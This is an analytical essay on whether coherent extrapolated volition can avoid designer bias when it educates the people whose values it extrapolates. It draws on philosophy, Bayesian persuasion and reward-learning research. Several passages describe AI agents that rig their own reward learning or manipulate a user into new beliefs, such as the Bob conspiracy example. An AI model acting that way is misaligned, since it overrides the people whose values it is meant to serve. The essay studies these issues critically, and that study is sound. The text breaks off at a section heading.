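# Whether value extrapolation can be free of programmer bias when it educates the people whose values it reads

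## Value extrapolation and what counts as programmer bias

Value extrapolation means working out what a person or group would want under better conditions, for example with more knowledge or more time to think. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, it is one answer to what a very powerful system should aim at. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI act on whatever humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on (*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, 2004).

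Extrapolating people in this way means adding facts, arguments and experience to them. The designers ("programmers" in Yudkowsky's text) have to choose what to add, in what order and words, and when to stop. The curriculum is everything they decide about the teaching. Programmer bias is the influence on the result that comes from the designers' choices and not from the people being extrapolated. Whether extrapolation can avoid it depends a good deal on which kinds of influence we call bias.

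### Why extrapolate wishes

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers six things an AI could align with, and the problems with the first three are reasons to turn to extrapolation. An AI that follows instructions too literally gives people what they asked for even when it isn't what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can rest on mistakes. The preferences people reveal in their behaviour include preferences for things that harm them, and people who have had few opportunities often learn to want little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. The fourth candidate is therefore what a person would want if she were rational and informed. This is close to full-information accounts in philosophy, on which what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew everything relevant.

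Yudkowsky's example is a man called Fred who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and he describes what went wrong in several ways: Fred will be disappointed, he will look back and wish he had chosen otherwise, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked box B if he had known where the diamond was.

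These all give the same result in the diamond case, which is why it feels so easy. Fred has only one fact to learn, so there is no order to choose, the wording hardly matters, and nobody worries about when to stop. Learning it changes his belief about the boxes but not his wish.

Yudkowsky then asks Fred a harder question about what the code of a well-behaved AI should look like. Fred is a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of AI, so learning one fact isn't enough. He needs whole background disciplines, new skills, perhaps more intelligence, and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks even a successful crash course would take years. He adds that different Everett branches of Fred (parallel histories in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics) would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognise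 any of those later Freds, who had given up so many of the beliefs he grew up with.

At this point the four formulations of the problem no longer agree. After years of schooling, Fred may be satisfied with whatever he chooses and look back without regret, simply because the schooling changed what satisfies him. The third formulation also stops applying, because Fred no longer has a fixed wish ("the diamond") that the new knowledge merely helps to fulfil.

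Some questions can be answered without educating Fred. He may have no idea what a paperclip or a solar system is, but Yudkowsky is surely right that Fred would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. The difficulty arises when the answer depends on things Fred has yet to learn, which is probably the case for most of the interesting questions facing an AI that is to shape the future of the species. Gabriel makes the same point more generally. Aligning an AI with informed preferences means applying a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences people actually show, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. Observing Fred, however closely, does not establish which correction to apply.

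### The 2004 definition

Yudkowsky defines CEV in a single sentence that he describes as poetic, and then glosses it clause by clause. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is its wish if people:

- "knew more": if Fred knew where the diamond was, he would ask for box B.
- "thought faster": someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simpler way. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to cover thinking smarter as well.
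- "were more the people we wished we were": Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve, and tells himself it is because Steve hurts others. In fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to outgrow it. With the hatred turned down he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
- "had grown up farther together": the extrapolation includes people's dealings with one another. It does not show what each would become alone in a padded cell.

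The remaining clauses concern what to do with the wishes that come out:

- "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": if humanity's course hangs on decisions it has not made yet, the AI leaves those options open.
- "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": strength and clarity count as well as numbers. A weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%.
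- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": only those desires go in that the person would want to go in.
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite or replace itself, so that the designers write only its first version, the initial dynamic.

Yudkowsky supplements the definition with three quantities, which he calls ad hoc and expected to replace. Spread is how unpredictable or random an extrapolated wish is, as when the most anyone can say is that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, and at long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible. Medium distance matters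 most here because Yudkowsky defines it by education, as the case where the person would need extended teaching and argument before the wish became obvious in retrospect.

Yudkowsky would let one person extrapolate another's values only a short distance. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, because people are unreliable at extrapolating each other's values and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He would let an AI extrapolate further because he thinks different precautions apply to it. The proposal therefore relies on long education by an AI, which nobody has yet tried.

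*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement that Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in 2023, reduces the list to three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge together with some self-control. It also warns that even terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" look complicated and value-laden, and that CEV is therefore a poor target for a first attempt at advanced AI.

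Recent writers tend to treat CEV as a predecessor but keep some distance from it. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that CEV assumes the idealised state to be a truer picture of human values than the messy preferences people express today. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists CEV among its antecedents but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Both doubts bear on programmer bias. If a person's educated self has no special claim to speak for the uneducated one, it matters more who did the educating. Different teachers may also well lead people to different endpoints if there is no single one.

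### How the knowledge gets in

When a reader asked how to extrapolate what people would think if they knew more, Yudkowsky described adding new knowledge to a detailed model of an individual mind, having it think for a year, and seeing what its opinion becomes after fifty years of growing up. CEV approximates an idealised version of the result.

Each step leaves many choices open, including which knowledge to add, whether it arrives as bare sentences, memories, or understanding, whether the person spends the year alone or among friends, and which books they have. The fifty years of growing up must also take place in some society, and a person who spends them in a monastery will presumably turn out differently from one who spends them in a trading port. Yudkowsky partly recognizes this when he suggests that the extrapolation may leave out some social influences as not worth following, such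 as seeking out the most appealing trash-talk television show. This is a decision about what to teach, and an easy one to agree with. He leaves it to the extrapolated volition itself, but the first version of the procedure needs some policy about television before there is any such volition to consult.

The teaching could happen to real people or to detailed simulations of them, or an AI could just predict how it would go. Yudkowsky expects something close to prediction. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, so switching it off might amount to killing someone. Prediction can avoid this, just as a person can imagine how a friend would react to news without creating a second friend. The AI might then report only a statistical property of the whole population. In Yudkowsky's example, it is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and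 82% of people agreeing on some proposition.

Predicting what Fred would want after his education still requires a curriculum, even though no lesson ever takes place. The prediction must assume a particular education, or a weighted mixture of educations, and a different assumption would give a different prediction. Yudkowsky explains that he talks about individual minds in such detail because he is defining what he wishes to approximate. The curriculum is part of that definition. If the designers leave it vague, the AI will fill the gap with whatever habits it got from the training they chose.

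Predicting people's values may also require programmers to decide whether to allow sentient simulations. Yudkowsky worries that forbidding them could create systematic biases or block the extrapolation on particular moral questions, such as what makes a simulation sentient.

He also says that the key is to set up the question so that approximating the answer becomes a matter of simple fact. This seems right once a curriculum has been chosen. What Fred would come to want under it is then a fact about Fred (or a range of facts with probabilities attached) that a good enough predictor could find, but the choice of curriculum is not a fact about Fred.

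### The problem in symbols

Let p be a person with her present beliefs, wishes and habits of thought, and let e be a curriculum. V(p, e) denotes the values p holds after e. The designers draw up a set E of admissible curricula and pick e from it.

In the diamond case, V(p, e) is the same for every curriculum e that contains the one relevant fact, but nothing guarantees this in the hunter-gatherer case. If e and e′ contain the same lessons in a different order and V(p, e) ≠ V(p, e′), the result is path dependent, but curricula can differ in other ways too.

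If Fred's development is partly random, V(p, e) is a probability distribution rather than a single set of values. Spread is then the width of that distribution for a fixed e, while the curriculum's influence is the gap between the distributions for e and e′. Even if Fred's response to each curriculum were perfectly predictable, so that there was no spread, two curricula could still produce opposite answers. Yudkowsky does speak of figuring things "both ways" and computing the spread, and a procedure that ran many curricula and pooled the results would show their disagreement as spread. But a procedure that ran only one would show no spread in this case, and its answer would look certain even though another curriculum would have produced the opposite one.

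Yudkowsky's restatement contains an everyday example of V(p, e) changing with e. A person prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggestion for helping her is to work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. But Yudkowsky adds that the answer may vary wildly with exactly how one explains this to her, and in that case he would fall back on something simpler, such as letting her choose among all three at once. That is fine for pizza, but the fallback is still a decision by whoever is helping, and offering all three at once may well favour a different topping than offering them in pairs would.

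### Four things "free of bias" could mean

V(p, e) can depend on e without anything being wrong. This section separates four standards, which are working distinctions and not established terms.

- Invariance: every admissible curriculum yields the same result. For all e and e′ in E, V(p, e) = V(p, e′).
- No steering: results may vary with the curriculum, but not towards the designers' own values. The result lies no closer to what they want than it would if someone without their values had picked e.
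- Endorsement: the people taught would accept the curriculum, both beforehand, as p, and afterwards, as the person with values V(p, e).
- Correctness: the curriculum has only the influence that the right way of teaching would have. If e* is that way, V(p, e) = V(p, e*).

An example from machine learning shows that a process can pass no steering but fail invariance. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn what to aim at while already acting on it, and so can interfere with their own learning. In their running example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, and decides by asking one parent, whose answer is final. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and the child has no idea which it will be. Asking either parent then gives even odds of banker and doctor,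 so the child cannot make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask, and the arrangement passes no steering. Yet in half of the possible cases the parents disagree, and there the choice of parent decides the career, so the arrangement fails invariance.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, and that banking is the easier way to earn rewards (10 against 1, in the paper's numbers). As Armstrong and colleagues observe, the child then picks a career by picking which parent to ask, so the no-steering condition also fails. Only the child's knowledge had to change for this to happen, not the parents' teaching. This matters for CEV, where the chooser may have a machine that predicts V(p, e) for any e.

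The paper's terms for the two properties are "uninfluenceable" (the result depends only on how the world is) and "unriggable" (the agent's actions do not shift the result on average). They are similar to invariance and no steering, but not identical. Unriggability has a weakness because it constrains only the average, as a chess example in the same paper shows. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets its reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it gains when its own side loses. Each of the two possible rewards still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A curriculum could do something similar to a population. If it turned every pacifist into a militarist and every militarist into a pacifist,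 in equal numbers, the average would not change, but hardly anyone would say that the procedure had read people's values.

Invariance can hold even when the designers bias the result, because they choose which curricula are in the set E. In the paper, uninfluenceable always implies unriggable, but there the agent can follow any policy, not just those the designers admit. Suppose every curriculum in E ends with the same month of drill in the designers' favourite doctrine, and the drill works. All the results agree, so invariance holds, yet everyone ends up with the designers' values. Agreement among curricula is therefore evidence against bias only to the extent that the curricula vary.

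*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a useful case for endorsement. Bob is an ordinary user whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him the right material. He currently wants never to see it, even if he were to become a believer, but once converted he would want always to see it, even if he were to stop believing. The first exposure counts as −100 by his original values and each later one as +100 by his new values, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Bob would approve if asked only afterwards, so endorsement must require approval both before and after the change. Endorsement can hold where invariance fails. A student who would gladly enter either law school or medical school, and would be glad of it afterwards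 in both cases, endorses two curricula that may leave her with quite different values.

Correctness is the most attractive of the four and the hardest to apply. A child who learns arithmetic from a good teacher ends up believing what the teacher intended, and nobody calls that bias. So a curriculum's influence might be innocent whenever it comes from getting things right. But the function V does not identify which e gets things right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's case also fits other stories, in some of which the influence looks desirable. For instance, if a literacy course replaces the conspiracy material, a reluctant pupil who later can't imagine not reading has the same numbers as Bob.

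Requiring a system to be truthful rules out some forms of programmer bias, but not all. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems should aim at competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, regardless of people's preferences. A teacher under those limits could not lie to Fred, even for his own good. But Kazeev and Phan would still let such a system decide how to frame information, what to emphasize and when to present it, as an honest clinician may. Those are curricular choices, and a designer could use them to steer Fred.

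### Neighbouring problems

Programmer bias differs from error because it can remain even when the work is perfect. If Fred is wrongly taught that the diamond is in box A, the AI mispredicts his reaction, or the code has a bug, someone has made a mistake that better work would fix. But two teams could each teach Fred only truths, predict V(p, e) without error, and write flawless code, and still disagree about what he wants because they chose different lessons for him.

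Baum (2020) divides the design of an AI that acts for a group into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them into one). The curriculum is part of measurement, so standing and aggregation are two further choices. If S is the set of people who count and A is the rule for combining their views, the output is A applied to V(p, e) for every p in S. When S contains only Fred, there is nothing left to decide about standing or aggregation, but how to teach him is still an open question.

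In CEV the separation is incomplete, though. Coherence depends on how strong and how unmuddled people's wishes are, and teaching can change both. A course that changed no one's opinions but gave one minority clearer reasons for what it already believed would raise that minority's weight in the total. And since people are to grow up "farther together", each person's education includes the other people, so adding someone to S also changes everyone else's education.

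Somebody could also tamper with the people before the extrapolation begins. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how anyone able to shift a society's actual values could bias an AI that takes its values from that society. In the notation above, this changes p but not e. It is a real worry for CEV, but a propagandist with no access to the code could do it, whereas programmer bias comes from the people who write the procedure.

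### What Yudkowsky already grants

Yudkowsky already acknowledged in the 2004 CEV paper that the designers' choices "will make huge differences", whether they like it or not, and not merely in the way that any small event can alter the course of history. Handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and so is the choice of mechanism for doing it. He leaves open whether different reasonable starting definitions would lead to essentially the same endpoint or to several, each best by its own criterion. If there are several, he is content so long as life is good in the one that humanity reaches. He does not promise invariance, in the sense used above, and doesn't seem to think he needs it.

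He does rule out practices that are close to steering. Designers would be "taking over the world by proxy" if they wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the search for whom to listen to, and gerrymandering if they tried one version after another until the result suited them. He would let them stop the system but not adjust it. They might stop it through a Last Judge, who looks at the outcome and answers only yes or no.

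Yudkowsky's test for designers is whether they are following the advice they would give to people whose values they abhor. He imagines brilliant, cautious al-Qaeda programmers and asks what he and they could recommend to each other. He thinks both sides would settle on extrapolating the values of all humanity. The programmers would also want the extrapolation to run to medium distance, which they believe is far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam. Yudkowsky presents this as a story about agreement, but the programmers also favour a particular stopping point because of where they expect it to lead. Under the no-steering standard, it makes no difference that he might have picked the same point for his own reasons.

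He was probably less worried about such things because he pictured the choices as being about mathematical viewpoints, optimisation targets and training games, with no mention of Democrats or Republicans in the initial dynamic. That may be true of the code, but it is much harder to believe of the lessons. Before Fred can say what an AI should do on behalf of humanity, he has to learn something about what governments and religions have done to people, how markets work and what animals feel, and whoever prepares those lessons must decide what to include.

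## Choosing which facts and experiences people are given

The simplest way to avoid choosing what Fred learns would be to teach him everything. More information usually improves what people want, as Loeb illustrates at the start of *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). A thirsty person stops wanting the liquid in a glass once he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting this when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. If some information improves a wish, all of it should presumably produce the best wish available, and nobody could accuse the designers of leaving out facts unfavourable to them.

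Philosophers worked out this idea in detail before anyone proposed it for AI. Their versions differ in how much information they require and whose wish counts.

### What Brandt and Railton require

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt describes what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, which he regards as value-free reflection. The patient repeatedly calls relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time, and Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. The patient has to consider "all available relevant information". Velleman (1988) explains that, roughly, information is available if it is accepted by the science of the day or supported by public evidence, and relevant if having it in mind would affect what the patient wants. So Brandt doesn't require omniscience, and the wish that counts is the patient's own at the end of the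 treatment.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, requires much more. He imagines an ordinary person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, including the laws that govern them, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. For Railton, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself because the two have different needs. For instance, A may badly need information that A+ already has.

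Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he can't tell by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy drinking clear fluids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. In Railton's view, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus wishes it, and Lonnie-Plus is responding to those facts.

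Like Fred's diamond, this case depends on very little information, and almost any competent teacher would get the same result. For harder cases, Railton admits in a footnote that giving someone the knowledge and powers of A+ may disturb the psychology it was supposed to reveal. He says we would need a "perturbation theory" to correct for this, but doesn't supply one. A designer could use such a theory to separate the effect of the facts on V(p, e) from the effect of having been taught them.

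He still offers two reasons to expect a definite answer. We can often say how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires, so a long series of small changes might take us to A+, provided that their order doesn't affect the result. And people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so if a description fixed everything A+ believes, it might also fix what he wants. Railton calls each of these conditions a big "if". He adds that the description could fix the beliefs only "given a choice of language". This is a large qualification in Fred's case, because somebody would have to choose the concepts a hunter-gatherer would use to understand the truth about economics.

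### Why a selection remains

A real person can't take in everything. Suppose the designers have condensed the world's knowledge into forty lessons, and Fred has time for twenty. He could receive about 138 billion different sets of lessons, even ignoring their order.

Brandt's test of relevance, which keeps only what would make a difference to Fred, is a less neutral way to choose among them than it looks, because whether a fact makes a difference depends on the other facts he has. Suppose the diamond is in box B, which has the red lid, but a cloth covers both lids. If Fred learns only that the diamond is under the red lid, or only that box B has the red lid, he still asks for box A. He asks for box B only if he learns both facts. Designers who tested facts one at a time and dropped those that left his wish unchanged would drop both. They would have to test combinations instead, and there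 are too many to test them all.

The test also counts changes in what people want that have little to do with learning. A detailed, accurate account of how surgeons open a skull may put a patient off an operation he needs. By Brandt's definition the account is relevant, because it changed what the patient wanted. Designers must judge whether to leave it out because revulsion is the wrong sort of change or include it because the patient ought to face it, and neither judgement follows from the facts about the surgery.

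Limiting people to available information also causes problems. Loeb objects that tying a person's good to the science of his day makes it depend implausibly on the date. The difficulty is worse for Fred because nobody around him has any science of AI. If he is given only what his own people could know, he learns nothing relevant to the question. If he is given what the designers' society knows, he learns what their textbooks teach, including any errors.

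Some supporters of CEV have suggested a method that might avoid lessons altogether. The AI would separate what a person ultimately values from what he believes, replace all his beliefs with its own picture of the world, and then work out what he would decide. This works when the wish stays fixed and only a fact is missing, as in the diamond case.

It is less clear what the method does with a wish that depends on a false belief. Suppose Fred wants above all to please the spirit of the river, and the AI's picture of the world contains no such spirit. Once that picture replaces his own, his wish has no object. Perhaps he valued clean water, or the good opinion of his ancestors, or perhaps he would drop the wish and feel its loss for years. A gradual education would let Fred work this out for himself, though how he did so would depend on the education. An instant replacement needs a rule for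 translating the wish, which the designers have to write.

### Lives that have to be lived

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that giving people facts isn't enough, because some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them. He also argues that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. He concludes from these two claims that the full-information approach is unworkable.

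Suppose Fred has to compare staying a hunter with becoming a tax lawyer. If Sobel is right, no description of the two lives is enough, however long and accurate, so an advisor has to live both.

The advisor could live the lives one after another and keep his memories. But if he lives the lawyer's life first, he will still remember central heating when he lives the hunter's. The hunter has never heard of it, and that ignorance is part of what his life is like. The advisor therefore learns what hunting is like for a former lawyer instead of what it is like for the hunter. Reversing the order distorts his experience of the lawyer's life in a similar way.

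The more promising version uses amnesia. The advisor forgets each life before starting the next, so that memories of earlier lives don't affect how he experiences later ones, and he recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that the advisor must still judge the lives afterwards, while remembering all of them, and that suddenly recalling a life may be very unlike living it. What felt like contentment to the hunter may look like resignation to a man who remembers a thousand other lives. Sobel also thinks the procedure might drive the advisor mad. Designers could stipulate that he stays sane, but a version of Fred who could stay sane through this may be too unlike Fred to represent him.

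Asking for a verdict within each life, before the memories return, would avoid the distortion but produce as many verdicts as lives. Sobel has a related objection that doesn't depend on the amnesia. People's outlooks change over time, so a person has many idealised versions, one for each moment of his life, and they may disagree. Choosing the version from one moment seems arbitrary. Combining them all requires a rule for weighing one version's wishes against another's, and full information doesn't provide that rule.

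His last objection is aimed at advisors like Lonnie-Plus. An advisor who has known something close to perfection may see the ordinary person much as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. That conclusion would come from the comparison with the advisor's own condition, and the ordinary life might be perfectly good. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general diagnosis, that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

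The worry about madness assumes that the advisor has human psychological weaknesses, which a predictive model need not have. Sobel's claim that one has to live a life to evaluate it is also open to doubt, because people who have lived a life are not always its best judges. A heroin addict, for example, may think that using heroin is a very good choice. Supporters of extrapolation reply that an advisor should know how strongly the addict would crave the drug without treating the craving as a reason to supply it.

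That is surely right about heroin, but it needs a rule for telling experiences that inform a person from experiences that merely change him. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) shows how hard that rule would be to state. In its example, David is miserable in a foreign country and turns on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his apartment. If he already loves music, he only lacks a fact. But he might come to love it only after hearing it, and in that case Zhuang doubts that the wishes of an idealised, music-loving David show what is good for the actual David, who does not yet care for music.

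Heroin and music can both turn people who were indifferent to them into enthusiasts. Most designers would expose people to music and not heroin, and I suspect few people would object. But the designers would make that choice because they already think music is good for people and heroin is bad for them. They would have to make the same kind of decision about less familiar experiences, such as a year in a religious order or a spell in combat, with less agreement about which are good for people.

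### Rosati's objection to a neutral viewpoint

Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) describes the ideal behind these theories as a "birds-eye point of view" that would take in every point of view a person might have in her possible lives. Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's two objections to this ideal in a review.

She first grants that the viewpoint exists, and questions its authority. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. To appreciate how this makes them feel, her advisor must be able to empathise with them. If the woman lacks empathy herself, she may not care what such a sympathetic advisor wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order the chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it. In the terms used for Fred, the curriculum needed to understand an option may also give the person the concern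 that decides the matter.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivation includes her ideals. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, the sympathetic advisor's advice does reflect part of her own motivation. Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" relies on a similar idea. This idea helps less with a woman who is content to be tactless.

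Rosati then argues that the viewpoint is incoherent. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine because tasting a flavour doesn't give you a new personality. Choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, since each life cultivates some sensibilities and destroys others, and normally a person has to be of a certain sort to appreciate either one fully. An advisor who appreciated both would have to change personality to suit each life. Rosati thinks the advisor would then have no stable personality left that could prefer one life to the other.

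If she is right, an advisor who gives a ranking must have got a standpoint from somewhere. It might be left over from the original person's temperament or come from how the designers built the advisor, and an observer who saw only the ranking couldn't tell which.

Norlin thinks she raises vexing problems about imagining such an advisor but doesn't prove that one is impossible. He considers it an empirical question whether real people would care about their advisors' wishes. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. An account that required a person to know everything she is capable of knowing might withstand these arguments.

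Even an advisor with perfect knowledge may still have to teach the person it advises. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a person's informed self can reasonably want them to want only what they could rationally come to want, which depends on what information the informed self could reliably convey to them. An informed self such as Lonnie-Plus can convey "you are dehydrated" in a sentence, but an advisor who has lived a thousand lives has much more to convey and so has to choose what to tell.

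### Defining a person's good and estimating it

Supporters of CEV answer objections of this kind by arguing that CEV can be useful without being perfect. Railton is trying to define a person's good, and a single counterexample is a serious problem for a definition. CEV only has to help an AI estimate people's values accurately enough that the world turns out to be a good place to live.

One model that takes advantage of this is a parliament, an idea its supporters take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Fred, from different points in his life and along different paths, and some of them then vote and trade with one another over what to do. Each delegate has to live only one life, so none needs amnesia. Disagreement between versions is no longer a problem either, because the voting is meant to settle it.

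However, no delegate can compare his own life with all the others, and somebody has to choose the delegates. If most of the possible paths would drive Fred insane, most delegates drawn at random would be insane. Excluding them requires a definition of insanity, and a designer who thinks that hermits are deluded will include fewer hermits.

The distinction between defining and estimating weakens Sobel's case against CEV, since many of his objections show only that an advisor might go wrong. It does less to address programmer bias. Random errors tend to cancel out when there are many delegates, but if none of them has learned anything about what animals feel, adding more delegates with the same gap won't correct it. Also, if no fully informed standpoint exists for Fred, "accurate enough" can't mean close to what he would say from that standpoint, so the designers need some other way to tell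 a good estimate from a bad one.

### Settling for enough information

Another response is to require less than complete information. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes between people's actual preferences, the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and the informed preferences they can form from accurate information and considered judgement. He rejects the ideal version as untenable and defends the informed one. On his view, a preference can count even if the person doesn't know everything and isn't wholly consistent, and how much she needs to know may vary with who she is and what she is choosing.

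This fits ordinary life well. Lonnie needs to know about dehydration but not organic chemistry. But someone has to decide when a person knows enough, and critics object that different methods reconstruct different preferences for the same person. Fumagalli replies that researchers can draw on several kinds of evidence, including factual questions that check whether people understand the choice in front of them, and can often narrow the answer to a range when the evidence still conflicts. He accepts that such reconstructions usually depend on assumptions about what welfare is, and attributes this to the notion of welfare itself. That may be a fair defence of an economist, because other economists can dispute the assumptions before anyone acts on them. But in an extrapolation procedure the same assumptions are programmer bias, even if they are reasonable.

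Fumagalli also discusses a rule from the economists Bernheim and Rangel that a designer could use. Under this rule, one option counts as better than another for a person only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the incidental features of the situation. If her choices vary with those features, the rule leaves open which option is better for her, unless she has made a demonstrable mistake.

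Applied to curricula, the rule would count Fred as preferring x to y only if no admissible curriculum would lead him to choose y when he could have x. It therefore requires invariance one question at a time and gives no answer where invariance fails. This is probably the most useful idea in this literature for anyone worried about programmer bias, but like invariance itself, it proves little if the designers admit only similar curricula. Bernheim also concedes that his approach "may not be very discerning" where people's choices are pervasively inconsistent, as Fred's may well be on the questions he needs years of schooling to answer.

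### Steering a perfect reasoner with the truth

Partial information can do significant harm even when it is true and the learner is clever enough to allow for what is missing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge cares only about getting the verdict right and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome truthfully.

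With no investigation the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she knows that the defendant belongs to a group of 60 of whom half are guilty. The probability of guilt is then exactly 0.5 and she convicts. The conviction rate is

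0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

which is twice what the whole truth would produce.

The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she draws the correct conclusion from each result. She assigns guilt a probability of 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, which averages to the 0.3 she started with. Bayes's rule guarantees this average but puts no other limit on how her beliefs vary between cases. As with the chess player in Armstrong and colleagues' example, a condition that holds on average still allows a lot of influence over what happens.

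The investigation has not helped her either. She convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right in 70 cases out of 100. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without investigating.

The same reasoning limits how much selection can achieve. Let t be the probability of guilt at which the judge convicts, and q the share of defendants she convicts. Her belief must still average 0.3 across all defendants, and it is at least t for each one she convicts, so q × t can't exceed 0.3. With t at 0.5, q can reach 0.6. With t at 0.9, the prosecutor could get at most a third of defendants convicted, barely above the 30% convicted under full disclosure. So a learner who needs strong evidence before changing a decision is harder to steer.

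Steering also depends on how beliefs turn into decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that the sender of information gains whenever the receiver wouldn't take the sender's preferred action by default and a small change in her beliefs wouldn't change what she does. The judge's all-or-nothing verdict meets both conditions. If her response instead rose in proportion to her belief, good and bad news would cancel out and the prosecutor would gain nothing on average. An extrapolation that ends in a yes or no is more like the verdict, so a designer who chooses the evidence can influence it more than an extrapolation that reports degrees of support.

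Full disclosure would end the effect, because the prosecutor can't sway a judge who always knows the truth. This is the best argument for giving people all the facts, and it works wherever there is little enough relevant evidence to share all of it, as there is for Lonnie. But the judge's question has two possible answers and an investigation could settle it, while Fred's question about AI has no agreed list of answers. The earlier problems with relevance and lived experience also make it hard to disclose everything relevant to his question.

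The judge in the model is better placed than Fred in other ways too. Kamenica (2019) explains in a survey of this research that the model concerns people who understand how the information was generated and respond to it rationally, but Fred won't know what his teachers left out. The judge also keeps the same values throughout, whereas Fred's lessons may change his. If they do, there is no fixed standard like the judge's for calling his final verdict right or wrong.

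Having a teacher who doesn't know her well can protect a learner. The prosecutor's plan depends on his knowing the judge's starting belief. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops that assumption by making him inexperienced. A small error can then ruin the original plan. If the judge's starting probability of guilt is 0.28 and he runs the investigation designed for 0.3, an incriminating result raises it only to about 0.476, and the judge acquits everyone. A cautious prosecutor would leave a margin for error and accept fewer convictions. Designers with an accurate model of Fred would need little margin, because they would know his beliefs before the first lesson.

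## Choosing the order, the wording and the stopping point

After the designers choose which facts and experiences to give Fred, they still have to decide what order to present them in, what words or pictures to use, and when to stop. The order is harmless for some learners, and the reason it is harmless for them helps explain what goes wrong for the others.

### Two learners

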